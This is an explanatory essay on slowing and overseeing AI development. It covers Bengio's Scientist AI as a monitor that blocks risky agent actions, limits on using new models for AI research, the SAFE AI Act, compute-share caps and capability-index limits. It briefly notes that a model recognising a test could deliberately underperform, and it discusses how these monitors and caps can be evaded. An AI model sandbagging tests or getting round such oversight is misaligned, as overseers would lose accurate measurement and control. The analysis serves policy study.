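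The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to foresee each way an AI agent might misbehave. But it depends on a system trained this way having no goals, which is hard to verify when nobody can interpret a large model's parameters. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a full-scale working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop one.

Someone could also turn the system back into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The program would add the missing autonomy to the model's existing skill. Companies have a strong reason to do this because customers will pay more for a system that finishes the work than for one that describes how. Even without such a program, a person can act on a dangerous answer.

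Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to supervise other agents. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. This is an active safeguard, and the limit needs to account for the number of actions. If agents took a million independent actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, the chance of serious harm on any given day would be 63 per cent.

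A narrower restriction would keep the newest AI systems out of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies might automate this work only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors could check when a model finished training much more easily than whether it has goals. But they would still have to identify which uses count as AI research, and a nine-month-old model could still be dangerous.

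### What the SAFE AI Act would measure

By late 2026, US legislators were considering limits on the pace of AI development. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would let CAISI, a federal AI centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing advanced models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

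The idea has some support in the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the building of their successors, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The draft wording leaves open what CAISI would measure. Computing power is the most obvious input to measure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes into making its models more capable. In their example of a company today, that share is 64 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid burst of AI-driven progress in AI) by a year. They don't expect this to be enough on its own and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

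Capping the share of a company's computing used for this work doesn't cap the amount. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces the computing for this work by a factor of 4.3, but if the company's total computing tripled every year, the amount would return to its original level after 16 months. The company would still progress more slowly than it could have without the cap.

Auditors would also have to decide which work counts, since some research, such as making a model follow instructions, could make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are unclear. In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that their basic method of logging and classifying work would not hold up against companies determined to evade it. They think extra auditing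 could limit the error to about 6 per cent. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also argues that limits on inputs are fairly easy to game, though they are easy to measure.

The other option in the draft is to measure capabilities directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest an index that combines scores from many tests, some kept private so that companies can't train for them. But points on such an index don't measure hazard, because a ten-point rise might come from better translation or from better hacking. A model that recognised a test could also deliberately do badly on it. A limit on how fast scores can rise sets no maximum, so it corresponds to Haddon's fourth strategy, changing the rate at which a hazard is released, rather than to reducing the hazard.

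Lifland and colleagues regard both kinds of measure as imperfect substitutes for risk, which they would prefer to limit directly. Their example is a maximum of 1 per cent existential risk a month, as judged by independent assessors, which would allow a total of 11 per cent in a year. If the limit applied separately to each of five companies and their risks were independent, the yearly total could reach 45 per cent. The limit would also depend on the assessors' opinions, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability.

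The SAFE AI Act, whose backers include one Republican, is not yet law. Hashim and colleagues consider its timetable the biggest weakness, because most measures would take effect only after 18 months. If efficiency triples every year, the same computing power will by then do about five times as much. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but could use them only once someone had recognised the danger.
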